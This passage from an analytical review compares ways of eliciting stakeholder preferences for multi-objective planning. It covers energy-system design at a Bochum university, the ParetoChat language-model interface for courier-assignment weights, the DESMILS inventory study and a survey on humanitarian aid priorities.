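With γ = 1, this is the ordinary additive value function. Bergup and colleagues used γ = 0.2. Suppose two objectives have equal weight, and one design scores 0.9 and 0.1 while another scores 0.45 on both. The additive function ranks the uneven design higher, by 0.50 to 0.45. With γ = 0.2, the uneven design's score falls to 0.34, below the balanced design's 0.45.

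The formula ranked all 691 alternatives for each stakeholder. The cheapest design came between about 50th and 200th, and only three stakeholders had it in the top tenth of their ranking. No design was in everyone's top tenth. But these top tenths had some technologies in common:

| Technology | Role in the stakeholders' top-ranked designs |
|---|---|
| Deep geothermal plant and waste heat from the data centre | Always at full capacity, for all 11 |
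| Air-to-water heat pumps for cooling | At least 56% of cooling, for all 11 |
| Biological waste plant, pellet boiler and groundwater heat pumps | In every top-ranked design for about eight; sometimes absent for the others |
| High-temperature heat pumps | In at most 10% of the designs for two stakeholders; substantial in the favourites of two others |
| Biomethane boiler | Much larger for one stakeholder, who wanted low investment costs |

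This is more useful to the university than a single winner because it suggests that the geothermal plant could go ahead while people still argue about whether electricity or biomass should supply the remaining heat. The disagreement also did not follow institutional lines. People from different parts of the university had similar rankings, so a meeting that gave each department one vote could have misjudged who disagreed with whom.

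People may disagree less than the lack of a shared design in their top tenths suggests, because many designs had similar scores. A design just outside a person's top tenth might suit her almost as well as her favourite. A better measure of conflict would be how much each person loses under the best available compromise.

One apparent conflict may also come from the way the researchers handled missing answers. Stakeholder 1 declined to weight the environmental objectives, saying that long professional experience made general statements difficult. The researchers then treated this as a low weight, although declining to answer doesn't show that the stakeholder considered the environment unimportant. They also partly attributed the high ranking of pellet boilers to the low importance of land use. They could have ranked the designs under several plausible environmental weights to see whether the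 disagreement remained.

The rankings also depend on what the model contains. Several stakeholders considered technical reliability important, but the researchers could not model it, and they lacked the data to include heat storage. The researchers recommend a joint workshop to discuss the trade-offs, which would be a useful check because a formula produced the rankings and people may not agree that the rankings reflect their preferences.

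### Using people's choices to generate more designs

Instead of asking for objectives, a program can infer what people want from the designs they pick. Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, tested this approach on Portugal's energy system, with a slack of 10 per cent. The program works as follows:

1. It generates a first set of designs, 260 in this case.
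2. Stakeholders pick their favourites.
3. It compares each favourite with the average design and notes which technologies differ from the average by more than 15 per cent.
4. It searches again, using more of the technologies that stood out as high and less of those that stood out as low. One batch of runs combines the features of all the favourites, apart from those that contradict each other.

Lombardi and Pfenninger did not involve real stakeholders. They assumed five preferences, such as low imports and little use of hydrogen, and for each one randomly picked a favourite from the 10% of designs that satisfied it best. This let them check the second set against known preferences, which would have been impossible with real people.

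Each design's score was the sum of its performance on the five preferences, weighted equally. In the first set, about 1 per cent of designs (about three) scored within 25 per cent of the best design found in either set. In the second set of 270 designs, 18 per cent (about 49) did, for a similar amount of computing.

But a high total does not mean that everyone would agree. A design that scores 1 on four preferences and 0 on the fifth totals 4, while one that scores 0.75 on all five totals 3.75. The first would count as the better compromise, even though people who hold the fifth preference might oppose it completely. Lombardi and Pfenninger say that producing more middle-ground options can enable a consensus but not guarantee one.

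The program can also infer the wrong preference from a choice. One assumed preference was to avoid concentrating onshore wind farms in a few regions. From the design representing it, the program inferred a wish for less onshore wind and more offshore wind, but someone with this preference may be happy with onshore wind farms as long as every region has its share. The second set did include a design that spread them more evenly, but the number of designs satisfying this preference increased less than it did for some other preferences. Designs with little new infrastructure became rarer, because the program works by pushing some technologies to high levels. A real stakeholder could correct such mistakes if the program showed her its inferences before searching again.

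*Interactive optimization for supporting multicriteria decisions in urban and energy system planning*, a thesis from the Swiss university EPFL, presents a tool called SAGESSE that gives planners more direct control. It displays plans on a parallel coordinates chart, which the planner also uses to indicate which part of the solution space to search next. The computer then samples new plans from that part and adds them while the planner works. This avoids computing every solution, which the thesis describes as impossible for large urban problems.

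Practitioners helped to develop SAGESSE, which the thesis applied to two Swiss projects, a new neighbourhood and the redevelopment of an existing one. The thesis reports that the method was effective in exploring hundreds of plans and revealing trade-offs. These applications show that the tool can work on real planning problems, but not that planners chose better with it than they would have from a fixed set of plans.

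### A plan that is public and lasts for decades

An a posteriori approach best suits a decision like Bochum's. Computing time matters little when the equipment will run for decades, and a fixed set of designs gives everyone the same evidence. If one official steers an interactive search, other people can reasonably ask which designs she never looked at. A public set also lets critics point to a specific design and ask why the planners rejected it.

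Stakeholders should still name their objectives before the search, as in Bochum, so that the analyst can describe each design in terms they care about. The law may also fix an emissions limit in advance. The decision on acceptable extra cost can wait, because people can judge it better once they see what the money would buy. The analyst can compute designs at several levels of slack, express each level as a household bill or an annual budget, and leave the limit open for debate.

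Hundreds of designs are too many for a public meeting. The Bochum rankings are a reasonable way to reduce them to a shortlist, as long as it includes the cheapest design, each group's favourite and a few compromises. Interactive tools are useful at this stage. If a workshop rejects every design on the shortlist for the same reason, the analyst can add that reason to the model and search again.

### What one person's preferences cannot settle

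Even perfect elicitation would tell the university only what each stakeholder wants. It would not say how to choose when they want different things. Suppose three people score three heating plans from 0 to 1:

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pumps | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Mixture | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Biomass | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.53 |

Heat pumps have the highest average score. Biomass wins a vote, because Ben and Carla both like it best. The mixture is the best plan for whoever is worst off, since nobody scores it below 0.6. Each of these rules is defensible, and asking Ana more about her preferences would not show which one to use.

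Averaging the scores also treats Ana's as equivalent to Ben's. A value function shows how one person compares plans, but not whether she cares more about the choice than someone else does. If the choice matters half as much to Ana as to the other two, her scores should count half as much, and biomass then has the highest total. Swing weights cannot measure this difference, because each person's weights add up to 1 however much she cares about the outcome.

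The rule can also affect the scores people give. If Ben knows the university will average the scores, he can help biomass by giving heat pumps 0 instead of 0.4. That lowers their average to 0.50, and the mixture wins. If he also lowers his score for the mixture to 0.3, its average falls to 0.50 too, and biomass wins with 0.53. A university can discourage this by asking people to explain their scores to one another. Agreeing on the rule before anyone sees the scores also helps, as it does with weights.

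Somebody must also decide whose preferences count. In Bochum, two utility providers helped define the objectives but did not take part in the second round, so their preferences did not affect the rankings. Two people represented the students, although most people who will study there in 2045 are still children or not yet born.

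## Which approach suits logistics?

A university may replace its heating system once in decades, but a delivery company has to assign orders to couriers every few minutes. Weekly routes and production plans fall between these extremes. Suppose a manager needs ten minutes to choose one plan with an interactive method:

| Decision | How often it recurs | Manager's time |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning orders to couriers | Every five minutes, 12 hours a day | 24 hours a day |
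| Setting order quantities for 94 parts | Once a week | Nearly 16 hours a week |
| Choosing a site for a depot | Every few years | Ten minutes |

For the couriers, the company has to fix its preferences before the software runs, because nobody could answer questions that fast. Spending weeks on this choice is reasonable because it will affect more than 50,000 decisions a year. For a depot site, planners have time to compare a prepared set of designs, as in Bochum. However, this advice is based on the similarity to energy planning, not on a test in logistics. For weekly decisions, a manager can examine some of the plans but not all.

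A person still has to set fixed preferences, and revise them when wages rise or a competitor promises faster delivery. Otherwise the software will apply an outdated trade-off between cost and delay every five minutes. Repeated planning also helps with revision, because each month produces a record of costs and delays that the manager can compare with what she wanted.

### Choosing weights by conversation

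The food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway fixes its preferences before optimisation. Its software generates thousands of possible assignments, each giving one courier a sequence of pickups and deliveries. It then selects a combination that covers every order and gives no courier more than one assignment. The three objectives are total pickup delay, total delivery delay and the couriers' total travel time to pickups, all measured in minutes. The live system combines them using weights or a strict order of priority, which the company can set separately for each market.

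Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, describes a program that helps managers choose such settings by exploring past cases. Gökhan Ceyhan works for the company. A session goes as follows:

1. The manager types a request in ordinary language.
2. A language model translates it into a scalarisation that the solver supports, such as weights, priorities or a reference point.
3. The solver computes a plan. If the manager has already seen it, the language model alters the scalarisation, with at most three attempts to find a new plan.
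4. The program reports the objective values and explains how it translated the request.
5. The manager saves or rejects the plan, or asks for another, for instance one between two earlier plans.

ParetoChat only translates each request, using earlier ones as context, whereas LILO learns a statistical model of the person's preferences from the conversation. In ParetoChat, the solver does all the optimising, so a misunderstanding can lead to a plan the person didn't want, but not to an impossible one.

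In a small example with 14 delivery plans, a user asked for a plan that balanced cost and delivery time equally. The program gave each objective a weight of 50 per cent and returned a plan costing 9,000 euros with an average delivery time of 36 minutes. The user then asked for about 30 minutes, and the program returned a plan with an average of 34 minutes at 25,000 euros. When the user asked for something in between, it returned a plan with an average of 35 minutes at 14,000 euros.

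As at the depot, the exchange rate set by equal weights depends on the ranges of the objectives across the plans compared. Across all 14 plans, a minute was worth 4,800 euros, so paying an extra 5,000 euros to save one was slightly too expensive. Across the Pareto-optimal plans alone, a minute would have been worth 5,000 euros, and the 9,000-euro and 14,000-euro plans would have tied. The program showed the user the weights but not the price per minute.

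### ParetoChat against NIMBUS and the reference point method

Ceyhan compared the three methods on knapsack problems with two, three and four objectives, and on set-partitioning problems with two, which resemble the courier problem. A language model, rather than a person, played the decision maker, following a user guide for each method. It received a score for every plan it was shown, but not the value function that produced the scores.

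The main measure was the value gap:

gap = (V\* − V) / (V\* − Vʷ)

Here V is the value of the chosen plan, and V\* and Vʷ are the values of the best and worst Pareto-optimal plans. The table gives the average gap over 30 runs and, in brackets, the number of runs that found the best plan.

| Problem and value function | NIMBUS | Reference point | ParetoChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, 2 objectives, linear | 1.0% (22) | 2.8% (7) | 0.8% (15) |
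| Knapsack, 3 objectives, linear | 6.4% (0) | 1.6% (7) | 4.2% (1) |
| Knapsack, 4 objectives, linear | 6.2% (3) | 1.6% (14) | 6.5% (5) |
| Set partitioning, linear | 0.3% (17) | 0.4% (19) | 0.4% (20) |
| Knapsack, 2 objectives, curved | 0.2% (15) | 0.1% (16) | 0.7% (9) |
| Knapsack, 3 objectives, curved | 1.5% (0) | 0.7% (4) | 3.3% (1) |
| Knapsack, 4 objectives, curved | 2.5% (2) | 1.2% (9) | 3.4% (1) |
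| Set partitioning, curved | 0.1% (21) | 0.0% (27) | 1.1% (18) |

ParetoChat found the best plan in 70 of 240 runs, compared with 80 for NIMBUS and 103 for the reference point method. It performed about as well as NIMBUS with linear value functions, but with curved ones it had the largest gap on every type of problem. Its results were also less consistent. On set partitioning with a linear value function, it found the best plan more often than the other methods but had the worst average rank, because some runs ended with poor plans.

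ParetoChat's advantage was that the simulated decision maker looked at only 5.3 to 6.6 plans on average, compared with 8.7 to 25.0 for the other methods. All three needed about six to nine requests, but NIMBUS and the reference point method can return several plans per request. When Ceyhan made the simulated decision maker continue for at least 15 rounds, ParetoChat's gap under a linear value function fell from 4.2 to 1.7 per cent on the three-objective knapsacks and from 6.5 to 3.6 per cent on the four-objective ones. Some of the weaker results therefore came from stopping early. Ceyhan did not give the other two methods extra rounds, so this test does not show that ParetoChat would catch up with them.

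Ceyhan uses the number of plans viewed as a proxy for mental effort, but a person also has to write requests and read explanations. They would also wait longer with ParetoChat, which took about 35 to 44 seconds per request, compared with 3 to 12 for the other methods. The same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both wrote and interpreted the requests. It may misinterpret what a manager means by "faster", so the benchmark probably underestimates translation errors.

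### What went wrong with the couriers

Ceyhan also reports two sessions on past courier cases. In a city with 349 orders and 284 couriers, equal weights gave totals of 166 minutes of delivery delay and 340 minutes of travel to pickups. Asking to minimise travel cut it by 54 minutes but added 202 minutes of delivery delay. That is 9 seconds less travel and 35 seconds more delay per order, a trade-off that a manager can judge more easily than a pair of weights.

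The session for a city with 449 orders and 284 couriers was less smooth. It included these requests:

| Request | Translation | Pickup delay | Delivery delay | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise delivery delay | Weight of 0.8 on delivery delay | 4 | 288 | 633 |
| Reduce it further and find the minimum | Same weights | 4 | 288 | 633 |
| Same request again | Weight of 0.9 on delivery delay | 4 | 285 | 668 |
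| Use a strict order of priority | Delivery delay, then travel, then pickup delay | 10 | 285 | 668 |
| Minimise pickup delay | Pickup delay first | 0 | 2,034 | 853 |
| Find a balance | Equal weights | 4 | 368 | 476 |

The user wanted the lowest possible delivery delay, which calls for a strict priority, but the program kept using weighted sums until the user asked for a strict priority by name. In the other city, it had translated almost the same request into a strict priority straight away. This inconsistency matters because people who type requests in ordinary language may not know which method to ask for.

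The strict priority then produced a dominated plan, with six more minutes of pickup delay and no improvement elsewhere. The error came from the solver, which does not guarantee optimal plans. An exact solver with the same priorities would have ranked the plan from the previous request higher.

Managers should test priorities on past cases, as the request to minimise pickup delay shows. The resulting plan had 4 minutes less pickup delay than the balanced plan, but 1,666 minutes more delivery delay and 377 minutes more travel. A better solver might have removed those 4 minutes while adding less delivery delay and travel. But if a manager put pickup delay first in the live settings without such a test, the software could make similar trade-offs all day.

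One past case is not enough for choosing weights, because the same weights can have different effects elsewhere. Equal weights gave an average delivery delay of about 29 seconds per order in one city and 49 in the other. Managers should therefore look at quiet and busy periods in each market before fixing the weights. Ceyhan reports that ParetoChat helps the company tune its settings, but the two sessions include no comparison of the new settings with the old ones. Ceyhan next plans to infer managers' preferences from records of their sessions and supply those preferences to the live software.

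### One manager and 94 parts

Production planning leaves more time for a person to take part. Wallenius's early experiment used a fictitious company, but in *DESMILS*, Kania, Afsar and colleagues (2023) worked with the supply chain manager of a real vehicle manufacturer. He had to decide how many of each of 94 parts to order over 24 weeks. The four objectives were purchasing and ordering costs, holding costs, inventory turnover and the service level, which is the chance of not running out during an order cycle.

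Using an interactive method 94 times would have taken the decision maker too long, so the researchers grouped parts that were similar in price, demand, size and other properties that affected his decisions. He looked at groupings with 7 to 12 clusters and chose the one with 10. He then used NIMBUS for one representative part from each cluster, and the program applied his preferences to the other parts.

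Each solver run took several minutes, so the researchers prepared the plans in advance. For one part, this took almost 24 hours and produced 568 plans. NIMBUS then chose from this set in response to the manager's answers.

For that part, he reached a plan he liked after three rounds and was about to stop. Then he looked at the safety stock and the extra ordering time behind the objective values, found them unacceptable and started again, asking for a service level of 0.9999 and accepting lower turnover. If the screen had shown only the four objectives, he would have approved the first plan.

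To apply his choice to another part in the cluster, the program sets a target for each objective:

target = the part's starting value × (value chosen for the representative / the representative's starting value)

It then uses these targets as a reference point. This works poorly for service levels. He raised the representative part's service level by about 1.2 per cent, to 0.999991, but the same percentage increase takes a part that starts at 0.912 only to about 0.92. In the final plans, nine of the other 14 parts in this cluster had service levels between 0.939 and 0.956. The representative part would run out in about nine cycles in a million, and the part at 0.939 in about one cycle in 16. He accepted these plans, although they lack the caution that made him start again.

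The published figures also do not fit the formula. He chose a turnover of 41.13 for the representative, slightly below its starting value of 44.65, so the other parts' targets should have fallen by about 8 per cent, but the listed targets are about 2.5 times the starting values. The paper may give the wrong starting point for the representative, but the example as printed does not show that the transfer worked as intended.

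The manager said the approach saved significant time, and Kania and colleagues report that the inventory value fell for all the parts. Both results are encouraging, but the study had no control group, and the manager co-wrote the earlier paper that supplied the model. Before relying on such a transfer, a company could ask the manager to plan a few of the remaining parts himself and compare his choices with the program's.

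### Priorities for emergency aid

Decisions after a disaster are urgent and do not recur on a schedule. Logisticians have little time to answer questions in the first week after an earthquake, so it makes sense to measure their preferences beforehand. Yet Gralla, Goentzel and Fine (2014), in *Assessing Trade-offs among Multiple Objectives for Humanitarian Aid Delivery Using Expert Preferences*, say that earlier models of aid delivery used objective functions with little validation of the trade-offs.

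Their survey also appears in Erica Gralla's doctoral thesis, *Human and Modeling Approaches for Humanitarian Transportation Planning* (2012), which is the source of the figures here. The participants were 18 facilitators at a logistics training course, with an average of 11.7 years of experience, and 12 master's students, with an average of 8.3 years. They imagined the first week after a major earthquake in cold mountains and chose between complete delivery plans in an adaptive survey. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature contributed to a plan's value, so participants did not have to state weights.

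An objective's importance is the difference in value between its best and worst levels, as a share of the total for all five objectives:

| Objective | Range in the survey | Facilitators | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested cargo delivered | 40% to 80% | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Priority between types of aid | Strict priority to even mix | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Priority between locations | Strict priority to even mix | 0.17 | 0.21 |
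| Speed of most deliveries | 1–3 days to 4–7 days | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Cost for the week | $0.5 million to $3.5 million | 0.10 | 0.21 |

At costs above 2 million dollars and deliveries below 60 per cent, the facilitators' average scores imply that another million dollars was worth spending if it delivered at least 3.6 percentage points more of the cargo. For the students, the figure was 12.7 points. Many of the students came from smaller organisations, for which 3.5 million dollars a week was an extraordinary sum. A model that used the same weights for every agency would therefore misrepresent some agencies' preferences.

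The survey is also evidence against using strict priorities. Shelter was the most urgent type of aid and some locations needed help more than others, but both groups preferred a mix weighted towards the urgent needs. Respondents explained that people with shelter but no sanitation may still fall ill. A lexicographic method based on the list of priorities would have sent all the shelter before any medical supplies, which most of these experts apparently did not want.

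The estimates for the facilitators are more reliable than those for the students. Respondents chose between the same two plans twice in the survey. Of the facilitators, 89 per cent gave the same answer both times, compared with 50 per cent of the students, the rate expected from random answers. The model also correctly predicted 89 per cent of the facilitators' answers to one question not used to estimate it (guessing would get 50 per cent) and 53 per cent to another (guessing would get 33 per cent). The estimates are useful for an average policy but too uncertain to replace a planner's judgement about a particular emergency.

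Gralla offers two ways to put the results into an optimiser. One is a utility function in which extra cargo adds less value once a plan delivers 60 per cent. The other uses the importances as weights and rescales each objective to run from 0 to 1. The utility function is safer because it keeps the survey's ranges. The weight of 0.33 refers to an improvement from 40 to 80 per cent of the cargo, so applying it to a scale from 0 to 100 per cent makes each percentage point count for two-fifths as much. The psychology students made the same range error with apartments and cars.

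The preferences also come from experts, not from the people receiving aid. Experts may better understand why sanitation matters, but they may also think about donors. Gralla suggests measuring recipients' preferences too, although this is hardly possible during an emergency. Agencies could instead ask people affected by earlier disasters, then let logisticians adjust the resulting weights when local needs differ.

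### How the evidence compares with radiotherapy

The evidence for logistics is much weaker than for radiotherapy. In several radiotherapy studies, physicians chose between plans for real patients without knowing how each plan was made. The logistics studies consist of a benchmark with a simulated decision maker, two courier sessions, one manager's experience and a survey of 30 people about imaginary plans. They show that the methods can work, but not that planners prefer the results to those of ordinary practice.

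A delivery company could run a better experiment than most hospitals, because it makes so many similar decisions. It could use its old weights on some randomly chosen days and the new ones on the others, then show managers the costs and delays without saying which weights produced them. After a few months, the company would know whether managers prefer the results of the new weights, and whether customers and couriers notice any difference.
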